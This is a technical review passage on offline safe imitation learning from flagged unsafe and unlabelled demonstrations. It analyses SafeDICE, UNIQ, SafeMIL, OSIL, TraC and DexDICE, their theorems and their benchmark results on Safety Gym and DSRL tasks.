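
The first two rows give the best evidence that bad examples help. Adding 10 or 25 of them raised the average by about 15 points, although five of the 18 datasets accounted for two-thirds of that gain. The paper estimates that two to five bad runs help about as much as one good run, which matters where bad runs are much easier to label.

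The gain also depends on tuning. The published settings range from 0.2 to 0.8 for ρ and from 3 to 30 for β, depending on the dataset. On one of the hopping datasets, the average score was 4.7 with β = 1 and 94.4 with β = 30. Someone who can't run trial policies would need another way to choose ρ and β.

DWBC's low score is weak evidence against simpler methods. The adaptation subtracts one discriminator's output from the other's to get a number c, then divides by c(1 − c) when weighting the good data. Where the two discriminators agree, c is zero and the weight is infinite. Near zero, the sign of c determines whether the policy is trained to copy a good action without limit or to avoid it.

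These experiments do not test safety, because "bad" means low-scoring and no safety costs are measured. The bad runs come from random or partly trained policies in the walking tasks, and from human demonstrations in four of the hand datasets. A learner that simply recognised competent behaviour would do well on this benchmark, whereas in the tasks that Jang and colleagues designed, the unsafe runs earn about as much reward as the preferred ones, or more.

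The comparison with SafeDICE is also uneven, since SafeDICE receives no good examples. The unlabelled sets are mostly bad, so the share of bad data to subtract is close to 1, where small errors in the density ratio have large effects. Its score still shows that SafeDICE is a poor choice for finding a few expert demonstrations in mostly incompetent data.

### UNIQ, with only bad labels

Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024), in *UNIQ*, had already developed a contrastive method for the labels that SafeDICE uses, bad examples and unlabelled data. It looks for a policy π and a reward function r that together minimise

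E_N[r] − E_π[r] − H(π) + ψ(r),

where E_π is an average over the policy's own visits, H(π) measures how varied its actions are, and ψ penalises extreme rewards. The reward function should be low on the flagged data, and the policy should earn as much of it as possible. Apart from the H term, this amounts to maximising a distance between the policy's visits and d_N.

The choice of ψ determines the distance. With a quadratic penalty averaged over the unlabelled data, the distance works out as

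½ Σ (d − d_N)² / d_U.

Unlike KL divergence, this is finite wherever the unlabelled data has any weight. In the corridor example, a policy that always turns safely scores 1.04 and the unlabelled mixture scores 0.38. The paper prints the penalty as t − t², but the squared term needs the opposite sign for the minimisation to have a solution. The drawback is that the objective is not convex, as Hoang and colleagues acknowledge.

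A policy can also differ greatly from the bad behaviour without being competent. Because the formula divides by d_U, it favours behaviour that is rare in the unlabelled data. If 1 per cent of recorded steps were an odd but harmless manoeuvre at the junction, a policy that always performed it would score 13. The H term and the final cloning step, which copies common actions more than rare ones, both counteract this effect.

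UNIQ estimates the ratio d_N/d_U with two discriminators. It then learns a Q function, computing the function's average over the flagged data by reweighting the unlabelled data, and extracts the policy by weighted cloning. Hoang and colleagues tested UNIQ on four Safety Gym tasks. The unlabelled data always contained 1,600 runs from an unsafe policy, plus 1,600, 400 or 100 from a safe one. The table gives average costs, with average returns in brackets, for the largest and smallest amounts of safe data.

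| | Point-Goal | Car-Goal | Point-Button | Car-Button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost limit | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Cloning only the safe runs | 26.0 (25.9) | 23.6 (26.2) | 29.1 (16.4) | 56.7 (4.4) |
| SafeDICE, 1,600 safe runs | 36.3 (26.6) | 36.4 (29.8) | 66.5 (23.0) | 116.2 (11.8) |
| UNIQ, 1,600 safe runs | 23.5 (20.7) | 15.4 (21.0) | 12.2 (8.8) | 35.9 (2.3) |
| SafeDICE, 100 safe runs | 50.7 (27.1) | 55.5 (35.1) | 128.6 (30.3) | 232.5 (24.7) |
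| UNIQ, 100 safe runs | 40.6 (26.4) | 53.1 (34.3) | 55.5 (14.9) | 144.0 (14.0) |

UNIQ had a lower average cost than SafeDICE in all 12 combinations of task and data. Its average cost was under the limit in five of them, while SafeDICE's was over the limit in all 12. This comparison actually tests safety, and it is stronger evidence for repulsion than ContraDICE's higher scores.

Part of UNIQ's reduction in cost comes from accomplishing less of the task. With 1,600 safe runs, it earned about half as much return on the two Button tasks as a policy cloned from the safe runs. Its cost per unit of return was lower than the cloned policy's on Car-Goal and Point-Button but higher on the other two tasks. On Point-Goal, the tenth of UNIQ's runs with the highest cost had an average cost of 101, slightly worse than SafeDICE's 95, although the uncertainty on UNIQ's figure was large.

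UNIQ's cost on Car-Goal more than tripled when the number of safe runs in the unlabelled data fell from 1,600 to 100. This contradicts Hoang and colleagues' argument that the reweighting makes UNIQ's result independent of the quality of that data. The reweighting corrects only the average over flagged behaviour. The final policy still copies its actions from the unlabelled recordings, so it has fewer safe examples to copy when those recordings contain fewer safe runs.

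The largest gap was on two running tasks with a speed limit, where 80 per cent of the unlabelled runs were unsafe. On the task with a simulated cheetah, UNIQ needed only one flagged run to reach an average cost of zero, with a return of 2,755, about the same as the safe policy's 2,751. SafeDICE's cost was 576, higher than the roughly 504 expected from a policy that reproduced the mixture exactly, so it removed no unsafe behaviour in this test.

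Hoang and colleagues also compared the methods on the Safety Gym recordings that Jang and colleagues had used. They again report lower costs for UNIQ on both tasks, so the recordings themselves can't be the reason for its advantage. However, they made 80 per cent of the unlabelled runs unsafe, which appears to be a higher share than in the original experiments, so the comparison doesn't repeat SafeDICE's original test.

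### What carries over to language models

Five of SafeDICE's seven researchers later worked on safety training for language models. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) starts from pairs of responses to the same prompt. Labels show which response in each pair people preferred and whether each response is safe. If people preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, SafeDPO swaps the two so that the safe response counts as preferred.

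It then applies direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that trains on pairs without a separate reward model. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, the DPO loss is

−ln σ{β ln[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − β ln[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)]},

where π_ref is the model before this training and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. It can never go below zero, so pushing an already improbable response further down earns less and less, unlike subtracting its log-likelihood directly. The gap between the two responses can still grow without limit, though, and *Suan* (2026) describes a variant of DPO that restrains it to reduce overfitting.

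SafeDPO also adds a margin that pushes safe and unsafe responses further apart. Kim and colleagues prove that the margin does not change the optimal solution. *BSO* (2026), which treats safety training as matching density ratios, criticises the margin as a heuristic because it does not follow from the objective SafeDPO is designed to solve.

Like SafeDICE, SafeDPO aims to avoid behaviour labelled unsafe, but its method is mostly different. It treats a whole response as one action, and responses don't affect which prompts come next, so there are no later state visits to track and a flow constraint would have no effect. SafeDPO also has a safety label for every response, so it doesn't need to estimate what share of unlabelled data is unsafe or find the unsafe examples in it, which is the problem SafeDICE and UNIQ were built to solve.

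## Learning a safety cost from whole trajectories

SafeDICE and UNIQ use labels of unsafe behaviour without estimating the cost of each step. Another approach is to learn a cost for each step from the same labels, then train a policy that keeps the predicted cost low. This returns to the constrained decision process, but with a learned cost instead of a hand-written one.

Each label covers a whole run, so the learner has to find the unsafe steps by comparing many runs.

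### Ranking runs

Suppose a network gives each step a cost ĉ(s,a), and C(τ) is the discounted total over a run τ. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons from 1952, converts two totals into the probability that run i is the costlier one:

exp C(τᵢ) / [exp C(τᵢ) + exp C(τⱼ)].

Training then raises this probability for pairs whose order is known from the labels. T-REX, a 2019 method by Brown and colleagues, learns rewards this way from ranked demonstrations. In *SafeMIL*, Burnwal and colleagues adapted T-REX as a baseline by ranking every unlabelled run above every flagged one.

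Ranking can locate the unsafe step because the costs of steps that two runs share cancel out. In the corridor example, the flagged trip and the safe trip both include the corridor and differ only in the turn. Their total costs therefore differ by the cost of the unsafe turn minus the cost of the safe one, and training can widen that gap only by raising the cost of the unsafe turn relative to the safe one.

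The method's flaw is that it ranks unlabelled runs above flagged ones even when both are unsafe. This does no harm in the corridor example, because two identical unsafe trips have the same total cost however costs are assigned, but it matters when unsafe runs differ. In the earlier example with a camera, 80 per cent of the flagged trips show the red-light turn and 20 per cent the pavement turn, but the unsafe drivers in the unlabelled data make both equally often. If costs must lie between 0 and 1, the ranking loss is smallest when the red-light turn costs 1, the safe turn 0 and the pavement turn 0.63. Ranking therefore underestimates the danger of the pavement turn but still detects some, whereas SafeDICE's density ratio for that turn is 1, the same as for ordinary driving.

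Another weakness of the baseline is that it multiplies each step's cloning loss by that step's learned reward. Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change any comparison between runs of equal length, but it turns weights of 0 and 1 into 10 and 11, which makes the method nearly the same as plain cloning. A poor score for this baseline may therefore reflect the weighting as much as the ranking.

### How SafeMIL compares bags

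In multiple instance learning, each label covers a group of examples, called a bag. SafeMIL uses bags of K runs and repeats four steps.

1. Draw one bag of flagged runs and one bag of unlabelled runs, with replacement.
2. Score each bag by the average predicted cost of its runs, (1/K) Σ C(τ), where ĉ(s,a) lies between 0 and 1.
3. Update ĉ with the Bradley–Terry loss, using the two bag scores in place of two run totals, so that the flagged bag scores higher.
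4. Update the policy by cloning the unlabelled runs, giving each run the weight exp(−C(τ)/β).

If a fraction p of the unlabelled runs is preferred, an unlabelled bag contains at least one preferred run with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p = 0.3, the chance of including preferred behaviour is 30 per cent for a single run and 94 per cent for a bag of eight. The published experiments use bags of 128, which almost always include preferred behaviour. To save computation, the bags contain segments of 5 or 10 steps instead of full runs.

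Large bags also connect SafeMIL to density ratios, although Burnwal and colleagues don't make this connection. As K grows, the gap between the two scores approaches

Σ [d_N(s,a) − d_U(s,a)] ĉ(s,a) / (1 − γ).

This is linear in ĉ, so the best cost is 1 for pairs that flagged runs visit more often than unlabelled runs do, and 0 for pairs they visit less often. By the mixture equation, d_N exceeds d_U exactly where d_N exceeds d_P, whatever the unsafe share α is. SafeMIL therefore does not need to estimate α, the most fragile step in SafeDICE.

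The drawback is that the ideal cost ignores severity. A lane change that makes up 11 per cent of unsafe driving and 10 per cent of preferred driving would be assigned the same cost as a collision. Averaging over large bags also loses some information. The pavement turn makes up the same fraction of steps in both datasets, so its cost is undetermined with very large bags, whereas ranking single runs gave it a cost of 0.63. This may be why bag size has no consistent effect in the experiments. Larger bags made the policy safer on a swimming task, up to a point, but on a navigation task bags of 1 and 8 did slightly better than larger ones.

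### Weighting whole runs

Burnwal and colleagues set β to 0.5, so each extra unit of predicted cost cuts a run's weight to about a seventh. In the corridor example, with a cost of 1 for the unsafe turn and 0 for everything else, the cloned policy still turns unsafely on about 8 per cent of trips. In the version with five junctions, an unsafe trip has a total cost of about 5, which makes its weight so small that unsafe turns almost disappear.

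Errors in ĉ add up in the same way. If ĉ is too high by 0.02 at every step of a long run, the discounted total rises by 2 and the run's weight falls by a factor of 55. A whole-run weight is also the same for every step, so in a hundred-step drive with one bad turn, the bad turn gets the same weight as each of the 99 good steps.

An alternative to weighting whole runs is to weight each step by 1 − ĉ(s,a). Burnwal and colleagues tried this on two tasks and found similar results, with step weights doing slightly better on one and run weights on the other.

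### Do unsafe runs have similar costs?

The theorem in *SafeMIL* states that a flagged bag outscores an unlabelled bag with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, the same as before. It assumes that all unsafe runs have similar costs, so one preferred run is enough to bring the unlabelled bag's average below the flagged bag's.

Real unsafe runs vary in cost. In the walking task used to test SafeMIL, preferred runs had an average cost of 12 and unsafe runs 325. Suppose the unsafe runs' costs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100. With p = 0.3 and bags of eight, the flagged bag then has the higher true average about 91 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent if all unsafe runs have the same cost. Bigger bags reduce this effect because they average out the variation.

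Large bags do require flagged runs to cost more on average than unlabelled ones. Suppose people report minor scrapes, which cost 100 on average, but not the worst speeding, which costs 400 on average. If 70 per cent of the unlabelled runs involve such speeding and the rest cost 12, the unlabelled average is about 284. Larger bags would then make the wrong order more likely, which is the opposite of what the theorem predicts.

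Ranking the runs correctly does not guarantee that ĉ resembles the true cost, either, because any function that is higher on flagged runs gives the same ranking. In all six test tasks, the flagged runs also earned more reward on average than the preferred ones (2,941 against 2,502 in the walking task), so a network that assigned higher cost to behaviour that earns more reward could also satisfy the ranking.

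### SafeMIL's results

The experiments use 50 flagged and 200 unlabelled runs from each of six tasks in the DSRL benchmark. In three of the tasks, a simulated robot has to move quickly without breaking a speed limit, and in the other three it navigates around hazards. The table shows each method's average cost per run minus that of a COptiDICE policy trained with true costs, so lower is better.

| | Cloning | Ranking | SafeDICE | SafeMIL |
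|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, speed limit | 14.7 | 9.3 | 6.9 | 1.2 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 89.8 | 60.4 | 142.6 | 10.2 |
| Ant, speed limit | 38.5 | 25.7 | 41.0 | 0.9 |
| Point-Circle | 83.4 | 4.8 | 65.4 | 39.2 |
| Point-Goal | 10.3 | 11.0 | 11.1 | 5.6 |
| Point-Button | −10.7 | −15.1 | −11.1 | −10.3 |

SafeMIL had a lower cost than SafeDICE on five tasks, and the difference on Point-Button was well within the margin of error. The improvements on Swimmer and Ant were large. SafeMIL lost little return, achieving at least 83 per cent of SafeDICE's normalised return on every task.

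Burnwal and colleagues summarise these results as a median performance 3.7 times better than the best baseline. They divide the best baseline's score by SafeMIL's on each task, which gives ratios from 0.12 on Point-Circle to 29.9 on Ant, and take the median. But zero on this scale is the cost of a reference policy, so the ratios depend on that policy's cost, and the differences in cost are a better guide than the 3.7. On Walker, SafeMIL's advantage over SafeDICE is 5.7 units of cost, which they report as a factor of 5.5. If the reference policy cost 12 per run, like the preferred recordings, the ratio of actual costs would be 1.4. On Point-Button, all the scores are negative, so a ratio is meaningless.

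Ranking did much better than SafeMIL on Point-Circle, with a score of 4.8 against 39.2. The fifth of its runs with the highest cost averaged 28 above the reference, compared with 107 for SafeMIL. The paper doesn't explain the difference. One possible reason is segment length, since SafeMIL used 10-step segments on the navigation tasks and the ranking baseline used 5-step segments. *OSIL*, a later paper by the same team, found that shorter segments worked better on this task.

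SafeDICE's scores may understate the method. The unlabelled data excluded runs with intermediate costs, so it was close to the two-part mixture that SafeDICE assumes. Yet SafeDICE was no better than cloning on Ant, Point-Goal and Point-Button, and clearly worse on Swimmer. The settings may partly explain this. For SafeDICE, Burnwal and colleagues used a learning rate 30 times smaller than Jang and colleagues did, and they list a gradient penalty of 10 rather than 0.1. If both define the penalty the same way, a hundredfold increase would flatten the discriminator's outputs, push α̂ towards 1 and leave a policy close to plain cloning. Rerunning SafeDICE with its published settings would show how much of SafeMIL's advantage remains.

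### OSIL and runs with intermediate costs

Burnwal and colleagues designed OSIL to handle high-reward unlabelled runs with a range of costs, which they think SafeDICE cannot do. In the earlier speeding example, SafeDICE removed only the fastest group. A learned cost could in principle do better, because a network that assigns a high cost to driving 40 miles per hour over the limit may also assign a high cost to driving 30 over.

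OSIL's cost network has two parts. An encoder converts each state-action pair into a vector z of length one, and a linear layer converts the vector into a cost between 0 and 1. The encoder uses a contrastive loss, which is small when steps from the same 5-step segment have similar vectors and steps from different segments do not. For steps i and j in the same segment, the loss is

−ln [exp(zᵢ·zⱼ/0.1) / Σₖ exp(zᵢ·zₖ/0.1)],

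where k runs over the steps in the batch. Neighbouring steps therefore tend to get similar costs, so the approach to a collision looks dangerous as well as the collision itself. A drawback is that the loss also separates segments from different runs when they show the same behaviour, such as ordinary corridor driving.

Removing this loss made the policies costlier on every task except Swimmer, with little change in return.

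The linear layer learns from the same pairwise ranking as the T-REX baseline, which ranks every flagged run as costlier than every unlabelled one. Burnwal and colleagues criticise ranking methods for assuming that unlabelled runs are safe, so it's odd that OSIL relies on the same comparison. They acknowledge that some pairs are wrong, but argue that the ranking is reliable enough because unlabelled runs cost less on average, an argument that applies equally to the baseline's ranking.

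The larger difference is in how OSIL trains the policy. It learns a cost value function Q(s,a), the predicted discounted cost of taking action a and then following the policy. Each update moves Q(s,a) towards

ĉ(s,a) + γQ(s′, π(s′)).

The function Q can therefore penalise a harmless action that leads to a dangerous state. SafeDICE's multipliers ν have a similar effect. But π(s′) may be an action that is not in the data, and then the data cannot correct Q's value for it. If that value is too low, the policy will favour the action. SafeDICE avoids this risk by evaluating only recorded actions.

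### Cloning with an adaptive penalty

Burnwal and colleagues start from a constrained problem, which is to clone the unlabelled data while keeping the predicted cost under a limit b. The loss that OSIL actually minimises is

−E_U[ln π(a|s)] + λE[Q(s₀, π(s₀))],

where s₀ is a starting state. The penalty weight λ adapts during training:

λ = λ₀ / mean of exp[Q(s₀,a₀) − Q(s₀,π(s₀))],

where a₀ is the recorded action. If the policy's action has a predicted cost 1 higher than the recorded action everywhere, λ is 2.7 times λ₀. If it is 1 lower, λ is 0.37 times λ₀.

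This loss no longer contains the limit b. An ordinary multiplier rises until the policy meets the limit, but this one depends only on whether the policy has a higher predicted cost than the recordings. A limit would be hard to set because ĉ has no units, so a predicted total of 10 does not correspond to any particular number of violations. Instead, the user controls caution through λ₀, set to 0.01 for the speed-limit tasks and 0.005 for navigation. On Point-Circle, results were sensitive to λ₀, although the adaptive version could reach lower costs than a fixed penalty. Choosing λ₀ well may therefore require trial runs, which an offline method is meant to avoid.

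### What OSIL's return bound implies for safety

OSIL has one theorem. If π_U is the policy behind the unlabelled data and J_r is expected discounted return, then

J_r(π) ≥ J_r(π_U) − [2ε/(1 − γ)] √D,

where D is the largest KL divergence of π_U from π in any state, and ε is the most that a single action's value can differ from the average for its state. A policy that stays close to high-reward data must itself earn a high reward. This justifies using cloning as a substitute for the missing reward.

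The bound is stated for reward, but the same proof works with cost in its place. It then shows that a policy close to the data has a cost close to the data's. When the data is unsafe, the closeness that protects the return therefore also limits how much safer the policy can become.

In the corridor example, a policy that never turns unsafely gives zero probability to an action that π_U takes 40 per cent of the time, so the divergence D is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing about the safest policy's return. If the policy turns unsafely on 4 per cent of trips, D is at least 0.64, and with γ = 0.99 the bound allows the return to fall by 160ε.

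The algorithm also minimises the average divergence over recorded states instead of the largest. The divergence may therefore stay high in rare states, which Burnwal and colleagues consider tolerable because π_U seldom visits them. This is less reassuring for safety, since accidents tend to happen in rare states and the learned policy may reach those states more often than π_U did.

### OSIL's results

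For the tests, the unlabelled data includes every run with above-half reward, whatever its cost, and the 50 flagged runs come from the 30 per cent with the highest cost. On Walker, the average cost was 616 for flagged runs and 125 for unlabelled runs. The team used the same six tasks for SafeMIL.

Burnwal and colleagues report that OSIL was nearly 2.8 times better than the best baseline in safety, averaged over the six tasks. The scale again starts at a reference policy, here a Constrained Decision Transformer trained with the true rewards and costs, so the ratio has the same weakness as SafeMIL's 3.7. The paper shows the individual task results as learning curves, without a table of scores. OSIL's costs were comparable to the reference policy's on both groups of tasks. On Walker, most of the baselines also reached low costs, so that task is weak evidence of OSIL's advantage. The Ranking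 baseline came second overall.

The team attributes SafeDICE's poor results in these tests to the intermediate-cost runs, but there may be another cause. SafeDICE also did poorly on the SafeMIL data, which had no such runs, and both sets of tests used a gradient penalty of 10. Intermediate costs may well hurt SafeDICE, but this comparison can't separate their effect from that of the settings.

A more informative test replaced OSIL's learned cost with the true one.

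| Task | Did learned totals match true totals? | Effect of using the true cost |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, Ant | Yes | Almost none |
| Swimmer | Partly | Almost none |
| Point-Circle | Yes | Better performance |
| Point-Goal, Point-Button | Partly | Higher reward |

On Point-Goal and Point-Button, policies trained with the learned cost were still low-cost but earned less reward than policies trained with the true cost, possibly because the learned cost also penalised some harmless behaviour.

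In further tests on Point-Circle, performance declined gradually as the number of flagged runs fell from 50 to 5, but OSIL outperformed the baselines throughout. It also outperformed them when the researchers replaced 20 per cent of the flagged runs with ordinary unlabelled ones, though its performance worsened as they added more noise.

When both datasets included low-reward runs, neither OSIL nor any baseline learned a safe policy on Point-Circle or Point-Goal. Burnwal and colleagues explain that a robot can earn a low reward in many ways, such as standing still, circling or heading in the wrong direction, and 50 flagged runs cannot cover all of these as well as the dangerous behaviour. Anyone using OSIL on real logs would therefore have to filter out low-reward runs first, without reward labels to identify them.

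Neither paper compares SafeMIL with OSIL. Their scores use different data and reference policies, so it is unclear whether OSIL's value function improves on SafeMIL's simpler weighting.

### Methods that need rewards

Inverse constraint learning also infers a cost from demonstrations, but it starts from safe experts. *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan, Xu and Liu, 2024) introduced ICSDICE, which does this offline using DICE. ICSDICE assumes that the experts earn as much reward as their constraints allow. According to Seo and colleagues, it treats a state-action pair as risky if a policy that outperforms the experts would visit it more often than they do. Suppose the unsafe turn in the corridor example is a shortcut with twice the reward. If the experts never take it, the assumption implies that a constraint rules it out,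 so ICSDICE gives it a cost.

This reasoning requires observed rewards, which the SafeDICE setting lacks. It can also lead to the wrong conclusion that a shortcut is unsafe when the driver just didn't know about it. Seo and colleagues add that recovering a cost is ill-posed, because many cost functions explain the same demonstrations. SafeMIL and OSIL have a similar problem. In the corridor example, every trip includes the corridor, so ranking trips doesn't determine the cost of driving through it.

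TraC avoids learning a cost altogether. Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2024), in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, use known rewards and costs to sort whole runs. Safe runs with high rewards are desirable, while unsafe runs and the safe runs with the lowest rewards are undesirable. The policy itself then serves as the classifier. Each run gets a score

ψ(τ) = k Σₜ γᵗ ln[π(aₜ|sₜ)/π_ref(aₜ|sₜ)],

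where k is a positive constant and π_ref is a clone of all the data. Training minimises −ln σ(ψ) on desirable runs and −ln[1 − σ(ψ)] on undesirable ones. As with DPO, neither loss can fall below zero.

On DSRL's 38 tasks, TraC kept its average cost under the limit in all three families of tasks. Cloning only the safe runs also did this, but TraC earned more reward, for example 0.53 against 0.18 on the driving tasks. When Gong and colleagues trained TraC on undesirable runs alone, the policy earned very little reward and sometimes had very high costs. In the SafeDICE setting, only undesirable runs are labelled, so a learner would have to get the behaviour worth copying from the unlabelled data.

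Seo and colleagues tested TraC without true labels, using discriminators to guess which steps were safe and which were high-performing. TraC still met the cost limit on 29 of the 38 tasks, but its average reward on the driving tasks was only 0.23. This suggests that TraC's high rewards depend on accurate labels, though the comparison is rough because the two papers' test procedures differ.

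## Restricting the imitator to demonstrated safe actions

DexDICE (Seo et al., November 2026) learns from recordings of what is allowed, whereas SafeDICE, UNIQ, SafeMIL and OSIL learn from recordings of what to avoid. It copies a few fast drivers as closely as possible, using only actions that a few cautious drivers also took. It also learns from a large unlabelled set.

### Why matching the cautious drivers makes a policy slow

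Suppose the junction has three exits: a slow road, a quick road that is equally safe, and a dangerous shortcut. Write d_C and d_F for the occupancy measures of the cautious and fast drivers. One way to combine them is to take DemoDICE's objective and put the cautious data in place of the unlabelled data, which gives

D_KL(d‖d_F) + β D_KL(d‖d_C).

The table compares the result with a policy that copies the fast drivers but never takes an exit that the cautious drivers avoid.

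| | Slow road | Quick road | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious drivers | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Fast drivers | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Matching both, β = 1 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Fast drivers, without the shortcut | 20% | 80% | 0% |

Both policies are safe, but matching both sets of frequencies makes the car take the slow road on most trips, only because the cautious drivers preferred it.

With exact frequencies, a smaller β would fix this. At β = 0.1 the policy takes the slow road on 26 per cent of trips and still never takes the shortcut, because any use of it makes the second divergence infinite. But a trained network rarely estimates a frequency as exactly zero, so a smaller β makes the policy faster but less safe. If the network estimates that cautious drivers take the shortcut once in 1,000 trips, the policy takes it on 4 per cent of trips at β = 1 and 37 per cent at β = 0.1.

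Seo and colleagues compared the two approaches in an 11-by-11 gridworld with unsafe zones between the start and the goal, where they could compute occupancy measures exactly. Restricting the support gave high returns and low costs regardless of how well the cautious policy performed. Matching frequencies gave lower returns when the cautious policy performed poorly, even with the best β from a range of 0.01 to 100.

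Support constraints come from offline reinforcement learning, where they stop a policy from choosing actions that the data doesn't cover. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an early version used in BEAR and criticises existing policy constraints as too conservative. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) describes another version, which divides each recorded action's weight by how often that action appears in the data, so common actions get no advantage. These methods restrict the actions available in each state, while DexDICE restricts state-action pairs, so it also rules out places where the cautious drivers never went.

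### The objective and its multiplier

Let I(s,a) be 1 if the cautious drivers ever visit a pair and 0 if they never do. DexDICE minimises

D_KL(d‖d_F), subject to Σ I(s,a) d(s,a) = 1 and the flow constraint.

Because d sums to one, the equality holds only if the cautious drivers also visited every pair that the policy visits.

The derivation then follows SafeDICE's, with an extra multiplier λ for the equality. The weight on each recorded pair is exp(A − 1), where

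A(s,a) = ln[d_F(s,a)/d_U(s,a)] + λI(s,a) + γE[ν(s′)] − ν(s).

The λ term multiplies the weight of every pair inside the safe support by e^λ relative to pairs outside it. With λ = 5, that factor is 148, and the policy in the three-exit example would take the shortcut on 0.7 per cent of trips, down from 50 per cent with λ = 0. No finite λ brings this to zero, so training can only approach the exact solution.

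The weights apply to the unlabelled recordings, so those recordings must contain every pair that the policy needs. *Revisiting Distribution Correction Estimation for Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Dataset* criticises earlier DICE methods for relying on such strict coverage assumptions. Seo and colleagues partly meet this requirement by including the cautious and fast recordings in the unlabelled set.

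### Deciding which actions count as safe

DexDICE estimates which pairs the cautious drivers might visit, because nobody has a complete list. It trains a discriminator to tell cautious pairs from unlabelled ones, converts the discriminator's output into the ratio d_C/d_U, and accepts a pair if its ratio reaches a cut-off.

The user sets the cut-off by choosing κ, the share of cautious pairs that the method may wrongly reject. With κ = 0.01 and 10,000 recorded cautious pairs, the cut-off rejects fewer than 100 of them. A larger κ makes the permitted set smaller.

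The ranking is far from perfect. Seo and colleagues tested it on 11 tasks by measuring how often it scored a random safe pair above a random unsafe one. It did so between 64 and 95 per cent of the time, depending on the task, where guessing would give 50. It did better than four standard methods for detecting unusual data on eight of the tasks.

### Theorem 3

DexDICE's safety guarantee (Theorem 3 in the paper) states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the data, an ideal policy has zero probability of visiting the unsafe region. This region consists of all pairs in the unlabelled data that cautious drivers never visit, including any harmless ones.

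The proof uses the discriminator's output directly. A perfect discriminator would output d_C/(d_C + d_U), which is zero everywhere in the unsafe region and positive for every pair that cautious drivers visit. The trained discriminator's output may differ from this value by up to ε. The theorem also assumes a margin μ, larger than 2ε, such that only a small share κ₀ of the cautious drivers' visits are to pairs where the perfect output is μ or less.

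If ε = 0.04 and μ = 0.1, unsafe pairs score at most 0.04, while all but a share κ₀ of cautious visits score above 0.06. If κ is large enough for the cut-off to exclude the low-scoring cautious pairs, the cut-off is at least 0.06, so it also excludes every unsafe pair. An imperfect discriminator can therefore still guarantee zero visits to unsafe pairs.

With n independent cautious pairs, "large enough" means

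κ > κ₀ + √[ln(2/δ)/(2n)].

For κ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this requires about 18,400 independent pairs even if κ₀ is zero. Seo and colleagues used 10 cautious runs per task in their main tests, and these runs contain far fewer independent pairs than steps. At κ = 0.2, the requirement drops to 47 pairs, but the method may reject up to a fifth of the cautious drivers' recorded steps.

The theorem also requires every step of the cautious recordings to be safe, because a single unsafe step can put a dangerous action on the permitted list. But the benchmark counts a run as "safe" if its total cost is below 20, 40 or 80, depending on the task, so a "safe" run can contain many unsafe steps.

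The limit on discriminator error is just as demanding, because it applies to the largest error, not the average. One overconfident output in the wrong place violates it, much as one can ruin SafeDICE's estimate of α. If the theorem's conclusion held at κ = 0.01, at least 99 per cent of the recorded cautious pairs would score above every unsafe pair. The measured rankings fall well short of that, although they may look worse than they are if the test counted ordinary steps in unsafe runs as unsafe. Seo and colleagues say they use diagnostics to monitor the theorem's conditions but do not certify them.

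The theorem covers more than SafeDICE's bound does, but it is better read as a description of what would have to be true for the method to be safe than as a guarantee that any policy in the experiments is safe.

### What correcting actions recovers

The remaining assumption is that the policy never leaves the estimated safe support. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their trained policies violate this assumption, because they use a Gaussian distribution, which gives every action some probability.

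Across six tasks, an average of 14.9 per cent of the policy's steps used an action outside the estimated support. On a task with a simulated cheetah, the figure was 38 per cent.

Their remedy is to correct each action just before the robot takes it. If the discriminator scores the proposed action below the cut-off, a search adjusts the action to raise its score until it passes or the search reaches its iteration limit. This reduced the share of steps outside the support to 0.9 per cent. Average cost fell from 0.45 to 0.36 of the limit, and average normalised return fell from 0.65 to 0.62.

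The cheetah's cost fell only from 0.26 to 0.25 even though the correction removed almost all of its steps outside the support, so most of those steps must have been harmless. The correction also depends entirely on the discriminator, and a search for high scores may find actions that the discriminator overrates. In some states no action passes, so Seo and colleagues do not extend the theorem to the corrected policy.

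### Results on 38 tasks

Seo and colleagues used DSRL's 38 simulated tasks for the main comparison. Each method received 10 runs below the cost limit, 10 runs with a return above that of 90 per cent of the safe runs, and the whole dataset without labels. The table gives the number of tasks on which each method's average cost was within the limit, with the average normalised return in brackets. The versions of TraC and the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) tested used labels predicted by discriminators.

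| | Safety Gymnasium (21 tasks) | Bullet Safety Gym (8) | Driving (9) | All 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DexDICE | 17 (0.37) | 7 (0.59) | 7 (0.50) | 31 |
| DemoDICE-S | 18 (0.27) | 5 (0.46) | 9 (0.33) | 32 |
| DemoDICE-U | 10 (0.47) | 2 (0.63) | 0 (0.71) | 12 |
| TraC | 14 (0.19) | 6 (0.35) | 9 (0.23) | 29 |
| CDT | 7 (0.43) | 4 (0.44) | 9 (0.23) | 20 |
| Cloning the fast runs | 3 (0.46) | 1 (0.57) | 1 (0.76) | 5 |

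DemoDICE-S met the limit on one more task overall than DexDICE, and DemoDICE-S, TraC and CDT all met it on every driving task, while DexDICE failed on two. But DexDICE was better at combining safety with performance. On 19 tasks, counting near-ties, it had the highest return of the methods that met the limit, compared with nine tasks each for DemoDICE-S and TraC.

Some of its failures were large, with an average cost of 1.76 times the limit on one driving task and twice the limit on a task where a car drives in circles. Choosing the best κ for each task after seeing the test results would have raised the number of safe tasks from 31 to 36, but choosing κ this way requires trial runs.

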